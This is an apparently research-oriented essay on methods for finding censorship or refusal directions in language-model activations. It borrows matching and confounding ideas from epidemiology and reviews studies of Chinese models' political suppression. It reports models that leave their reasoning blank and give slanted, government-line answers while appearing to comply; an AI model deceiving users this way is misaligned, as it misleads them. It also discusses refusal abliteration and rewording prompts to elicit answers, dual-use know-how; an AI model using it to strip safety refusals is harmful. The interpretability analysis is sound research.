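Half of the political prompts and half of the others are dangerous, so the two traits are uncorrelated across all the prompts. Among the refused prompts, however, 96 of the 176 political ones are dangerous (55 per cent), compared with 80 of the 84 others (95 per cent), which gives a correlation of −0.41. If a refused prompt isn't political, something else must have made the model refuse it, and here that is nearly always danger.

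Suppose a researcher wants to know what is special about *political* refusals and subtracts the average activation for other refusals from the average for political ones. The average danger is 0.55 for political refusals and 0.95 for the others, a gap of −0.40, so the resulting vector points away from danger. This would make it look as if the model treated censorship and danger as opposites, when the contrast comes from how the prompts were chosen. Comparing all refused prompts with all answered ones avoids this problem, but the gaps in political content and danger are then equal, at about 0.51.

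In real prompt sets, too, a refusal may have a political cause, a safety cause or both. García-Ferrero and colleagues tested their models on 340 prompts about Chinese politics, some of which could count as incitement to insurrection. They consider a refusal rate of 30 to 40 per cent reasonable for this set.

### The two-by-two table

Sorting by topic and by response at once gives four cells:

| | Suppressed | Answered |
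|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive topic** | The model will not discuss the Tiananmen crackdown | The model describes the crackdown in full |
| **Ordinary topic** | The model declines to name a favourite colour | The model lists types of tea |

Write $\bar x$ for the average activation in a cell, with subscripts for the topic (sensitive or ordinary) and the response (suppressed or answered). The usual contrast runs across the diagonal, and splits into two parts:

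$$\bar x_{\text{sens,sup}} - \bar x_{\text{ord,ans}} = (\bar x_{\text{sens,sup}} - \bar x_{\text{sens,ans}}) + (\bar x_{\text{sens,ans}} - \bar x_{\text{ord,ans}})$$

The first bracket compares suppressed and answered prompts within sensitive topics, so sensitivity cancels and suppression remains. The second compares sensitive and ordinary prompts that the model answered, which leaves sensitivity. The equation always holds because it only adds and subtracts the same average, but these interpretations of the brackets are less certain.

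Sensitivity comes in degrees, but "sensitive" is a yes-or-no label, so a model that answers some sensitive questions may be answering the milder ones. The first bracket would then still contain some sensitivity, much as a crude measure of smoking leaves some of its effect in a coffee study. The refused and unrefused prompts may also differ in subject. The models that Cyberey and Evans took their evidence from left the working blank and refused for every prompt on Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. For 95 per cent of the prompts on Taiwan's sovereignty, they left the working blank but gave an answer with no refusal phrase. Comparing the two groups would therefore partly compare Falun Gong with Taiwan.

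Comparing prompts on the same subject would help, but a subject on which the model refuses everything offers nothing to compare.

### When a cell is empty

When a model suppresses every sensitive prompt, the sensitive-and-answered cell is empty, so a researcher can't compute either bracketed term in the equation. Epidemiologists call this a failure of positivity. An example is a health study in which every smoker drinks coffee.

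A nearly empty cell also makes the difference of means noisier. Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest model in García-Ferrero and colleagues' study, refused 92.35 per cent of the 340 political prompts by their measure, leaving only 26 answered. With a split of 314 to 26, the noise in the difference of means is about 1.9 times as large as with an even split. The team's extended training set added 1,500 prompts on code and mathematics and 2,000 everyday conversations, but these don't help because they go into the ordinary-and-answered cell, which was already full.

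Sampling several replies to the same prompt does not help either. The activation at the end of the prompt is the same whichever reply follows, so a prompt that the model refuses three times out of five has one activation and an intermediate refusal score.

Rewording can produce prompts on sensitive topics that the model doesn't refuse. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) extracted the topics of political prompts and inserted them into a template that asks whether the model can answer questions about them. Qwen 2.5 32B fully refused 39 per cent of the original prompts but only 5 per cent of the reworded ones. However, a model can just answer yes, without revealing anything about the topic. The reworded prompts are also more alike in form and less specific than the originals. Putting ordinary topics into the same template would at least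 give the sensitive and ordinary prompts the same form.

Changing the country in a prompt has a similar effect on refusals. In an example from Yadav and colleagues, the same Qwen model would not explain how to undermine the "One China" principle in international forums, but did explain how France could challenge the authority of the European Union. The French question counts as a sensitive prompt that the model answered if "sensitive" means politically contentious, but it belongs in the ordinary row if "sensitive" means forbidden in China.

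Language is another option for models like GLM-Z1, which refused some questions in Chinese that it answered in English. The activations will then also differ by language. To reduce this problem, a researcher can subtract ordinary prompts in the same language from each sensitive group before comparing the two:

$$(\bar x_{\text{sens}}^{\text{Chinese}} - \bar x_{\text{ord}}^{\text{Chinese}}) - (\bar x_{\text{sens}}^{\text{English}} - \bar x_{\text{ord}}^{\text{English}})$$

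This removes the effect of language if that effect is the same for sensitive and ordinary prompts. Some evidence suggests that models represent refusal similarly across languages. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) found that a refusal direction from one language works in others where the model has had safety training. But political censorship may depend more on language than refusal learned in safety training does.

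All these methods depend on the model still recognising the topic after the change. If new wording hides the topic, the model may answer because it didn't recognise anything sensitive, and the prompt doesn't belong in the sensitive row. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) raises this problem for harmful requests hidden in codes. The encoding may damage the model's recognition of harm or only how the model uses that recognition. Refusal rates cannot distinguish the two, so recognition has to be measured separately. The paper tried to settle the question with a probe, but the attempt failed, and it reports only behaviour.

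### Labels from stock phrases

The table is only as good as the labels for the responses. Cyberey and Evans based theirs on the first 15 tokens of five sampled replies:

$$\text{refusal}(x) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\, f(s)$$

Here $p(s \mid x)$ is the probability of opening $s$ given prompt $x$, and $f(s)$ is a score based on the phrases in the opening. "I cannot" scores 1 and "Sure" scores −1. Phrases that suggest hesitation score 0.5, an opening with signs of both refusal and compliance scores 0, and an opening that contains none of these phrases scores −0.5. Prompts with high scores go into the refused group, and those with low scores go into the answered group.

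Two of the phrases that score 0.5 are "highly controversial" and "controversial topic". A model that starts by calling abortion a controversial topic and then discusses it fully would be scored as halfway to a refusal. The response label therefore partly reflects topic sensitivity, so sorting by it can't remove that sensitivity. Conversely, a slanted answer with no stock phrase counts as probable compliance. The formula as written also gives scores close to zero when a model words its refusals in many different ways, because each opening is then improbable.

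Cyberey and Evans had a cleaner signal for "thought suppression", the line break after the marker that opens the model's reasoning. A double break means the reasoning will stay blank, and a single break means the model will start to reason. Their score is the probability of a double break minus the probability of a single one, so it needs no list of phrases and no sampling. They weighted activations by this score to compute the separate vector. Sensitive prompts had the highest average projection on it, followed by harmful and then harmless prompts.

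The table gives the percentage of prompts to which the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 responded with a refusal phrase or blank reasoning. There were 513 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 on politically sensitive subjects. Model size is the number of parameters, the values set by training.

| Model size | Refused: harmful | Refused: harmless | Refused: sensitive | Blank: harmful | Blank: harmless | Blank: sensitive |
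|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.6 | 1.6 | 25.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 59.8 |
| 7 billion | 23.0 | 2.0 | 32.4 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 75.3 |
| 32 billion | 25.7 | 1.8 | 43.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 74.8 |

Sorting by refusal phrases alone would miss much of the suppression. Depending on the model, between 33 and 44 per cent of sensitive prompts led to blank reasoning without a refusal phrase, and the answers often followed the government's line. In the 7-billion model, this sorting would put about 640 such prompts in the answered cell, so the contrast within sensitive topics would mostly compare refusals with slanted answers. About 350 of the sensitive prompts (24 per cent) led to neither blank reasoning nor a refusal phrase in this model. They are better candidates for the answered cell, although a reply can still be slanted after visible reasoning.

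Blank working also occurs outside the sensitive set. When asked how to use brainwashing to change someone's beliefs, the 7-billion-parameter model skipped its working and replied that China adheres to "core socialist values". The prompt doesn't mention China, and Cyberey and Evans had classified it as harmful. If "sensitive" refers to Chinese politics, cases like this belong in the ordinary-and-suppressed cell. They would be useful there because the style of suppression is recognisably political.

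### Labels from a judge model

García-Ferrero and colleagues found that stock phrases did not work for their newer models, and asked another model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, to grade the answers. The judge follows a rubric with twelve categories of refusal, including misinformation, feigned ignorance and "reframing", where the model seems to comply but avoids the substance. It gives each answer $k$ a grade $z_k$ from −1 (not a refusal) to 1 (a refusal). The prompt's score is a weighted average,

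$$c(x) = \sum_k w_k z_k,$$

with larger weights $w_k$ for answers that the model finds more probable. Prompts above zero count as refused, and for computing vectors the team treated scores between −0.15 and 0.15 as neutral.

This comes much closer to capturing suppression as a whole than stock phrases do, but the vector can no longer separate refusing from slanting. The rubric also covers some behaviour that many people would not call censorship. In one example, the prompt asks for a "propaganda assault" blaming Communist Party campaigns in 1964 for later famines and purges, and a dry discussion of administrative procedures counts as a refusal. That response does leave out the deaths, but a model might also decline to write propaganda on any subject.

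A judge that labels responses also sees the topic, so it may label a cautious answer about Tiananmen evasive and an equally cautious answer about tax law balanced. Epidemiologists guard against the same problem by not telling the person who assesses a patient's outcome what the patient was exposed to. Hiding the topic from the judge is hardly possible here, but human coders could check whether it errs more often on sensitive topics. Using separate judges for topic and response would also be wise. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that when a refusal phrase changed a safety model's harmfulness label, it was also more likely to change the model's refusal label.

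García-Ferrero and colleagues report five answers per prompt, but say they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If so, the five answers should be nearly identical, and most of the variation in a prompt's grades would come from the judge, whose output they sampled at random. An intermediate score would then reflect the judge's uncertainty more than the model refusing only some of the time.

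In García-Ferrero and colleagues' smaller dataset, sorting prompts by topic or by response makes little difference, because few political prompts are answered and few general ones are refused. The researchers describe the two groups, refused political prompts and answered general ones, as clearly separated, with few neutral examples. Better grading could not isolate suppression in such data, and neither could the ridge adjustment they apply to the difference of means.

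### Separating political refusals from safety refusals

Yadav and colleagues built the Politically Sensitive Prompts dataset of 3,600 prompts to find out whether a model refuses for political reasons or for safety. Half come from tweets that the platform removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. The other half come from a public collection of prompts about Chinese politics, which DeepSeek R1 70B adapted to other countries. GPT-4o sorts the responses into complete refusals, partial refusals, answers and failures. In a partial refusal, the model objects but then helps. A failure is a response that is irrelevant, nonsensical or a repetition of the prompt.

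The template about answering questions on a topic serves as their test of censorship. It drops the original request, which may be harmful, and keeps its subject. A model that refuses even then is presumably objecting to the subject. Let $R_r$ be the refusal rate on the original prompts and $R_c$ the rate on the reworded ones, both excluding failures. Yadav and colleagues define

$$S = 1 - \frac{R_c}{R_r}$$

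as the share of refusals that rewording removes. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, refusals fell from 25.8 to 11.8 per cent, so $S$ is 54 per cent. The paper concludes that most of this model's refusals are censorship, but by its own measure only 46 per cent of them remain.

The result for Llama 3.1 8B is weaker still, because 87 per cent of its responses to the reworded prompts were failures. Yadav and colleagues name it as another model that censors, and report that its refusal rate fell from 63.1 to 26.7 per cent. But the 26.7 per cent is the rate among the 13 per cent of responses that weren't failures, and complete refusals made up 3.5 per cent of all responses. Yadav and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the test measures. In the introduction, they treat a *fall* in refusals after removing political intent as a sign of censorship, but in the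 formal definition they count the refusals that remain.

In the country variations, most models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as Qwen, complied less with prompts about China than with prompts about the United States. Chinese censorship rules are unlikely to explain GPT-4o's result. The prompts about China may be more provocative, since the original collection was written to trigger censorship in Chinese models. If so, a difference in refusals between countries partly reflects a difference in how harmful the requests seem.

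GPT-4o's labels have been checked only to a limited extent. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three AI judges on 86 per cent of one model's responses and 97 per cent of another's, but it was one of the three judges, so its own vote raised the agreement. The dataset also excludes soft censorship by design. It is more useful as a source of prompts for filling the table than as a finished test of why a model refused.

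### Recognition and response measured separately

For harmful requests, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* comes closest to using the full table, with harmful and harmless in place of sensitive and ordinary. The cluster comparison by Zhao, Huang and colleagues amounts to a score for each prompt:

$$s(p) = \cos(x(p), \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x(p), \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

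where each $\mu$ is the centre of a cluster. If a position in the prompt encodes harmfulness, accepted harmful prompts should have high scores there and refused harmless prompts low ones. If it encodes refusal, the pattern should be reversed. Of all the token positions that the team compared around the end of the instruction, only the last token of the instruction itself showed the harmfulness pattern in every model. They had a reason to look at the formatting that follows it, because removing that formatting made the models refuse harmful instructions much less often.

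The clusters at the end of the input might still reflect mistaken judgements of harm, so the team designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing lead to different replies. They appended a question to each instruction asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a request to bake a cake, the normal reply is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

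This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The refusal direction's effect is less clear, because "No" is both the correct answer for a cake and a word that often goes with refusing. In the team's slides, adding the refusal direction also changes the reply for a bomb from "Certainly" to "No", which makes more sense as a push towards negative words than as a signal of harm. A reader of the online summary pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, and the team agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by producing refusal words directly.

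In a political version of this test, researchers could ask the model whether a question concerns a subject that is sensitive in China. This would separately measure whether the model recognizes the subject as sensitive, which tests with reworded prompts need, at least for models that answer honestly. Harmfulness may be easier to test, since safety training doesn't obviously teach a model to hide that a bomb is dangerous, while a censored model might hide that a subject is censored.

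The later paper *HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions. In the original study, training models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal harmfulness signal, which resembles the case of Yi.

### Different kinds of refusal

When there are no answered sensitive prompts, a researcher could subtract answered ordinary prompts from suppressed ordinary ones instead. This can replace the missing contrast only if suppression looks the same inside the model regardless of topic.

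*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, gives reason for doubt. It reports directions for eleven categories of refusal in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The directions for hate speech and assistance with crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92. But the direction for incomplete requests had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with a general safety direction, and −0.06 with the direction for harmless requests that merely look dangerous. A researcher who filled the ordinary-and-suppressed cell with refusals of incomplete questions could therefore get a direction that has little to do with censorship. None of the eleven categories is political censorship, so the paper doesn't show how its direction would compare with the others.

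The directions still have something in common. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each category, it listed the 1,000 features that best separated refusal from non-refusal prompts. At the middle layer it examined, 517 features appeared in all eleven lists. Adding any of the directions also made the model refuse more. They differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as an appeal to the law or a complaint about missing context.

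The study sorted prompts by dataset label and not by the model's response, so it is uncertain how much of the difference between directions comes from refusal. A direction for hate speech computed this way includes the topic of hate speech. The study did assemble 200 prompts, 50 for each combination of harmful or benign and refused or answered, but used them to test the effects of the directions, not to compute the directions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. Some of the variation among the eleven directions may therefore come from the model recognising different topics.

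Cyberey and Evans' figures suggest that political refusals differ from safety refusals in more than subject. Their distilled models left their reasoning blank in 95 to 99 per cent of refusals of sensitive political prompts, but in only 10 to 19 per cent of refusals of harmful prompts.

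## Building matched control prompts

However a researcher sorts the prompts, the comparison group determines what cancels in the subtraction. Questions about tea share so little with questions about Tiananmen that almost nothing cancels. A matched control is a comparison prompt that resembles the sensitive prompt in everything but the trait under study. Epidemiologists have matched people this way since at least the 1920s, and most of the problems they face have counterparts in matching prompts.

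### Pairing like with like

*Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) defines matching as any method that aims to give the compared groups similar distributions of background traits. In a study of coffee, for example, a researcher could pair each coffee drinker with someone who doesn't drink coffee but has the same age, sex and smoking history.

Exact matching accepts a pair only if its members agree on every listed trait, so it quickly runs out of pairs. Stuart cites a 1947 study that began with 671 people in one group and 523 in the other and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six traits. Researchers who work with prompts can write new ones, so they can easily give both members of a pair the same wording, length and language. But they can't match the events in the prompts exactly, because no other event has the same death toll, date, place and legal status as the Tiananmen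 crackdown.

Other methods accept near matches. Mahalanobis matching computes a distance between prompts $i$ and $j$ from all the traits at once:

$$D_{ij} = (z_i - z_j)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z_i - z_j)$$

Here $z_i$ lists the traits of prompt $i$, such as its length and how controversial people rate it. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ puts the traits on a common scale and keeps correlated traits from counting twice. According to Stuart, this method works well with fewer than eight traits.

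Propensity-score matching reduces the traits to a single number, the estimated probability that a prompt with those traits belongs to the sensitive group:

$$e(p) = P(\text{sensitive} \mid z(p))$$

The researcher pairs each sensitive prompt with the control whose score is closest, and can reject pairs whose scores are too far apart. Among prompts with the same score, the traits have the same distribution in the sensitive and control groups. Paired prompts can still differ in individual traits, since a very controversial but short prompt may have the same score as a milder but longer one.

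The score should come from a short list of traits. A classifier trained on the full text would identify nearly every sensitive prompt from names like "Tiananmen", so the scores would cluster near 0 and 1 and leave no overlap for matching.

Stuart also advises researchers to finish matching before they use any outcomes. They can then try several matching methods and keep the one with the best balance, without knowing which gives the best result. For a censorship direction, this means settling the controls before computing activations, so that a researcher can't keep changing them until the direction looks right.

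### Checking the balance

The usual measure of balance is the standardised mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar z_S - \bar z_C}{s_S}$$

$\bar z_S$ and $\bar z_C$ are a trait's averages among the sensitive and comparison prompts, and $s_S$ is its standard deviation among the sensitive prompts. Stuart recommends using the same standard deviation before and after matching. She cites a guideline that the absolute SMD should be below 0.25 and the ratio of the two groups' variances between 0.5 and 2. For a yes-or-no trait, a researcher can subtract one proportion from the other.

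The numbers in this balance table are invented. The first control set contains everyday questions, and the second contains questions about controversies outside China.

| Trait | Sensitive prompts, mean (SD) | Everyday controls, mean | SMD | Matched controls, mean | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversy, rated 1 to 7 | 5.8 (0.8) | 1.8 | 5.00 | 5.4 | 0.50 |
| Negative emotion, rated 1 to 7 | 5.0 (1.0) | 2.0 | 3.00 | 4.8 | 0.20 |
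| Length in tokens | 18 (6) | 12 | 1.00 | 17 | 0.17 |
| Share about China | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 (difference) | 0.00 | 0.95 (difference) |

Matching brings emotion and length within the guideline, but the SMD for controversy is still twice the limit. The imbalance in country gets worse because all the matched controls are about other countries. Stuart warns that matching can increase some imbalances, and suggests checking traits that weren't used for matching as well as those that were.

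She advises against using significance tests for this purpose, because their results depend on sample size. With 24 prompts in each group and equal variances, a t-test on the SMD of 0.50 for controversy would give a p-value of about 0.09, which many readers would take to mean the groups are balanced. With 240 prompts in each group, the same imbalance would be highly significant.

Meeting the guideline doesn't guarantee a clean direction either. In the earlier three-feature example, controversy had a standard deviation of 1.5 in the variant used to compare probes, so an SMD of 0.25 would leave a controversy gap of 0.375. With a suppression gap of 0.6, the controversy gap alone would limit the direction's cosine with suppression to 0.85. According to *Assessing Balance*, a guide to the matching software MatchIt, there is no single best measure of balance, because the balance needed depends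 on how the traits affect the outcome, which is unknown. For prompts, the balance needed depends on how strongly each trait shifts the activation.

### Matching when prompts are sorted by response

The effect of matching depends on how researchers sort the prompts. Matching balances the traits between topics when they sort by topic, as in a cohort study, and between refused and answered prompts when they sort by response, as in a case-control study.

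*Case–control matching* (Mansournia, Jewell and Greenland, 2018) illustrates this with a hypothetical population in which an exposure doubles the odds of a disease (a true odds ratio of 2.00). Because age affects both exposure and disease, the raw odds ratio is 0.86, and the exposure looks protective. Choosing healthy controls of the same ages as the patients raises the raw odds ratio to 1.68. Getting the true value of 2.00 requires adjusting for age in the analysis.

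Matching on age in a case-control study leaves a bias because matching also affects how many of the controls had the exposure. *Analysis of matched case-control studies* (Pearce, 2016) lists two common misconceptions about such studies, one of which is that matching by itself removes confounding.

If a researcher pairs each refused prompt with an equally controversial answered prompt, the two averages contain the same amount of controversy, so it cancels in the difference of means. But if the researcher used the same pairs to estimate how much more often the model refuses forbidden topics, the estimate would be too low unless they also adjusted for controversy. Forbidden topics tend to be controversial, so choosing controversial answered prompts also brings in more forbidden topics that the model happened to answer.

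### Overmatching

Matching on the wrong trait can remove the effect a researcher wants to measure. Mansournia and colleagues describe a study of deaths before birth in which the control for each death is the next surviving baby born at the same hospital. If the exposure affects which hospital the mother goes to, and the hospital affects the risk of death, matching on hospital removes part of the exposure's effect. Stuart's rule is never to match on a variable the treatment may have affected.

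Researchers could mistakenly match control prompts on something that suppression produces, such as a short answer. Refusals are short, so many controls with equally short answers would also be refusals, and subtracting them would remove part of the suppression signal.

Researchers could also match prompts on the sensitivity that triggers suppression, for instance by choosing controls with the same score on a sensitivity probe in the same model. The two groups would then have equal projections on the probe's direction, so subtracting one group's activations from the other's would remove anything suppression adds along that direction.

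Controversy ratings from people, or from a model without political censorship, are safer than the censored model's own ratings because its training can't have affected them. Matching prompts on these ratings controls for the sensitivity any reader would recognise, but not for extra recognition that censorship training may have added. This suits a researcher measuring the total effect of that training. A researcher who wants to isolate its effect on how the model responds to topics it recognises as sensitive has a reason to match on the model's own recognition too, provided the model answers some of the questions it recognises as sensitive.

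A control can also be too similar to the sensitive prompt. Mansournia and colleagues give the example of siblings, who share many genes but may also eat such similar food that a study comparing them can't measure the effect of diet precisely. Similarly, a question about the student movement of 1989 closely matches one about the crackdown, but a censored model may refuse both. Researchers should check that the model answers the controls freely. This check doesn't conflict with Stuart's advice about outcomes, because the outcome here is the activation and the exposure is whether the model suppresses a topic.

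Matching can't fix a failure of positivity, where a group needed for the comparison is empty. If a model suppressed every criticism of the Communist Party's rule, there would be no answered criticism of it to use as a control. Criticism of another ruling party would be the nearest substitute, but the prompts would then also differ in country.

Mansournia and colleagues recommend matching on only a few strong confounders and handling weaker ones in the analysis. For prompts, controversy and country are good candidates to match on, but actual control sets show that it is hard to match both at once.

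### Control sets in use

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compares DeepSeek-R1's responses on 646 topics, drawn from an archive of articles censored in China, with its responses on 20 baseline topics unrelated to China. The baseline mixes politically charged topics, such as the September 11 attacks, the US Capitol riot, the killing of George Floyd and internet censorship in Iran, with milder ones, such as the Nobel Prize in Physics and "Florida Man", a joke about odd crime headlines. Half of the baseline topics are specific events and half are broad themes, close to the 44 and 56 per cent among the censored topics. All the prompts were in Mandarin.

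The biggest imbalance is the country, and the template makes it worse. Prompts on the censored topics asked for a comment on "this social issue in China", while the baseline prompts left out "in China". A direction computed from these prompts would partly represent those words. Adding a country to the baseline prompts would make the two templates more alike.

The baseline is also small, with only 20 topics. The audit found an empty or blocked response, or an answer without any of the topic's keywords, for 84 of the 646 censored topics (13 per cent) and for none of the baseline topics. But if the true rate were 13 per cent in both groups, a baseline of 20 topics would produce no such cases about 6 per cent of the time. The audit also found no censorship in two groups of Chinese topics, environment and rural issues (15 topics) and technology and science (22 topics).

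Frank used two sets of matched prompts. The first, from which he computed his main political directions, pairs 24 prompts on six sensitive topics with "factually equivalent" controls that don't concern the Chinese Communist Party. The controls differ from the sensitive prompts in country and ruling party by design. They probably differ in controversy as well, since two questions about the same kind of fact can be unequally contentious. The paper's counts by topic add up to only 12 pairs, not 24, and four of the 12 concern Tiananmen. If the same proportions hold for all 24 pairs, a third of the average comes from that one event.

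Frank's second set has 32 prompts covering eight topics at four levels of intensity, from neutral to provocative. Each has a Western parallel with the same structure. The set pairs Tiananmen with Kent State, the Ohio university where National Guard soldiers killed four students during a protest in 1970. It pairs Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans, and Tibet with Western Sahara, a territory in north-west Africa that Morocco claims. This is the closest match of the three control sets because it holds the tone and type of event roughly constant. The pairs still differ in country, date and death toll, and in whether the government has acknowledged what it did. The United States has formally apologised for the internment, while China defends its policies in Xinjiang.

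Frank's checks on the second set are weaker than they look. He concludes that the design produced no confounded prompts because a Western model answered all 64 neutrally, but he excludes three prompts as confounded from some analyses. Neutral answers show that a model will discuss both subjects, but its activations may still represent one as more controversial. Frank also reports that for 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese version but not the parallel. If the three excluded prompts come from the other three pairs, he removed them because of how the models responded, which would inflate the difference in censorship between Chinese and Western topics.

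Researchers can keep the country constant by using ordinary questions about China as controls, as García-Ferrero and colleagues did. Pan and Xu report separate counts for 30 less sensitive questions among their 145. Using questions like these as controls would also keep the subject political.

| Control set | Traits that are roughly balanced | Traits left unbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* | Language, events versus themes | Country, the words "in China", probably controversy |
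| Frank's 24 controls | Kind of fact requested | Country, ruling party, probably controversy |
| Frank's 32 Western parallels | Tone, type of event | Country, date, death toll, official acknowledgement |
| García-Ferrero and colleagues' general questions | Country | Controversy, emotion |

No set in the table balances both country and controversy. A researcher could compute one direction with foreign controversies as controls and another with ordinary questions about China, then measure the cosine similarity between them. Stuart describes comparing several control groups as a test for hidden bias. A low cosine would mean that at least one direction contains a good deal of country, controversy or noise. A high cosine would be encouraging, although both directions could still share a trait that neither control set balances, such as official denial.

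The choice of prompts can greatly change a direction. In GLM-4-9B, Frank found a cosine of 0.93 at an early layer between a direction for harmful requests and the political direction from his first prompt set. With the political direction from his second set, the cosine was 0.16 (95 per cent interval −0.16 to 0.30). He attributes the difference to the narrower topics in the first set, but the controls could also have contributed.

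### What else changes with a name

A researcher who replaces Tiananmen with Kent State in a prompt wants to change only whether the topic is forbidden. Survey researchers have the same aim when they change one detail of a story and compare readers' reactions. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) calls two versions of a story information equivalent if readers form the same beliefs about its background from both. Otherwise, a difference in reactions may come from those beliefs rather than the detail under study.

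In their main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and was described either as a democracy or as not a democracy. The label changed readers' beliefs about all ten background traits the team asked about. People who read about a democracy were more likely to think the country was rich, mostly white, mostly Christian and allied with the United States.

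The team tried three remedies:

- Asking readers to think about the situation in general terms had little effect.
- Adding details about trade, alliances and military strength made beliefs about those traits and closely related ones more similar, but left large differences in region, wealth, religion and race.
- Making the type of government depend on chance worked best. In this version, an assassin shoots the president of a fragile democracy, who either survives or dies and is replaced by a military dictatorship.

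A language model's activations can reflect what its training text associates with a name. Kent State is associated with Ohio, the Vietnam War and four deaths, and Tiananmen with Beijing, the Communist Party and a far higher death toll. Adding "where soldiers shot protesters" to both prompts would state that detail in both but leave the other associations in place. Dafoe and colleagues expect readers to infer the other traits that accompany a stated one in the real world. If activations work similarly, changing whether a topic is forbidden will also tend to change the traits that made the government forbid it.

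Adding more details eventually makes a story implausible. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law. A question about Kent State that used Tiananmen's death toll would have a false premise, which could itself affect the activation.

Their check for such problems is easier to apply to prompts. They asked readers about background traits that should have been the same in both versions. Researchers could similarly ask people to rate both prompts in each pair on traits not used in the matching, such as the number of deaths or the wealth of the country, and report the SMDs.

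Researchers could train a model to avoid randomly chosen topics, which would provide the random assignment that Chinese regulators' choice of topics lacked.

### How many pairs a matched contrast needs

In the three-feature example, controlling the gaps made the vector shorter and easier for noise to turn. With $n$ prompts in each group, the formula given earlier puts the length of the noise at about

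$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}}$$

Take the controlled version of the example, with a suppression gap of 0.6 and two remaining gaps of 0.1. If the activation has $d = 4096$ entries and each varies by $\sigma = 0.05$ within a group, 24 pairs give noise of length 0.92, which is longer than the suppression gap itself. Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so the cosine with suppression is

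$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.92^2}} \approx 0.54$$

With 240 pairs, the noise falls to 0.29 and the cosine rises to 0.88. The table compares this with the uncontrolled version, which has gaps of 1.8 in controversy and 0.5 in rarity.

| Prompts in each group | Length of noise | Cosine with suppression, unmatched | Cosine with suppression, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
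| 60 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 240 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.31 | 0.97 |

Adding prompts improves a matched contrast a lot but barely improves an unmatched one. In this example, six matched pairs would do about as well as 240 unmatched prompts in each group. Matching would help less if the unmatched groups differed less in controversy, or if the matched prompts differed more.

Adding prompts to only one group soon stops helping, because most of the noise then comes from the smaller group. Contrasting 646 prompts with 20, as in the DeepSeek audit, would be about as noisy as contrasting two groups of 39.

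Pairs whose activations vary together have less noise. If the members of a pair share their wording and sentence structure, much of what is peculiar to one is also present in the other, and cancels. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the members, the length of the noise becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2d(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

A correlation of 0.5 within pairs has the same effect as doubling the number of pairs. It would raise the cosine for 24 pairs from 0.54 to 0.67, and a correlation of 0.8 would raise it to 0.81. This benefit is automatic, because the difference between the two averages equals the average difference within pairs.

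Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for comparing directions. When he compared the political direction in Yi-1.5-9B with a harmful-request direction computed from eight pairs, the cosine was 0.83. With 120 pairs for the harmful requests, it fell to 0.06. He attributes the first figure to noise, but noise of the kind in the formula would move the cosine towards zero. The high value suggests either that the noise was concentrated in a few dimensions or that the eight pairs shared some trait with the political prompts. The larger set also covered more subjects, including fraud and drugs, so it may have fixed an imbalance as well as reducing the noise.

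A direction can also be stable but confounded by other differences between the prompt groups. Frank repeatedly resampled his 24 sensitive prompts and 24 controls and recomputed the political direction. In Qwen3-8B, the new directions had cosines above 0.95 with the original from layer 12 onwards. In Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, the cosines ranged from 0.58 to 0.83. Frank takes the stability in Qwen as a sign that its training had installed a censorship policy. However, any large difference between the groups would make the direction stable, including a difference in which country the prompts concern or how controversial they are.

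### A matched contrast that had no effect

Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, reported that contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics produced a direction with no effect on refusal in one small Qwen model. The refusals concerned safety, but the result also matters for political censorship because it seems to suggest that matching removes what researchers are looking for.

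Petrov's explanation is that the topic accounts for most of the difference between unmatched groups, and that what remains after the topic cancels is too small to influence the model. This would make sense if the intervention depended on the length of the difference. But standard ablation first scales the direction to length one, as Frank does, so differences that point the same way have the same effect whatever their length. With this kind of ablation, a small difference is a problem mainly because noise can change its direction.

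Noise is therefore a plausible explanation, and the calculation above shows how serious it can be with a few dozen pairs. Overmatching is another, because a harmless question about a dangerous subject may partly activate the model's representation of danger. Subtracting that question's activations would then remove part of the signal that triggers refusal. The unmatched direction would have worked because it included that part, which would make it partly a harmfulness direction.

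Further experiments could distinguish these explanations. If noise was the problem, using many more matched pairs should produce a direction that affects refusal. If overmatching was the problem, more pairs of the same kind would not help, but using controls that cover the same topics and that the model recognises as less dangerous should.

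## Separate controls for controversy, rarity and emotional valence

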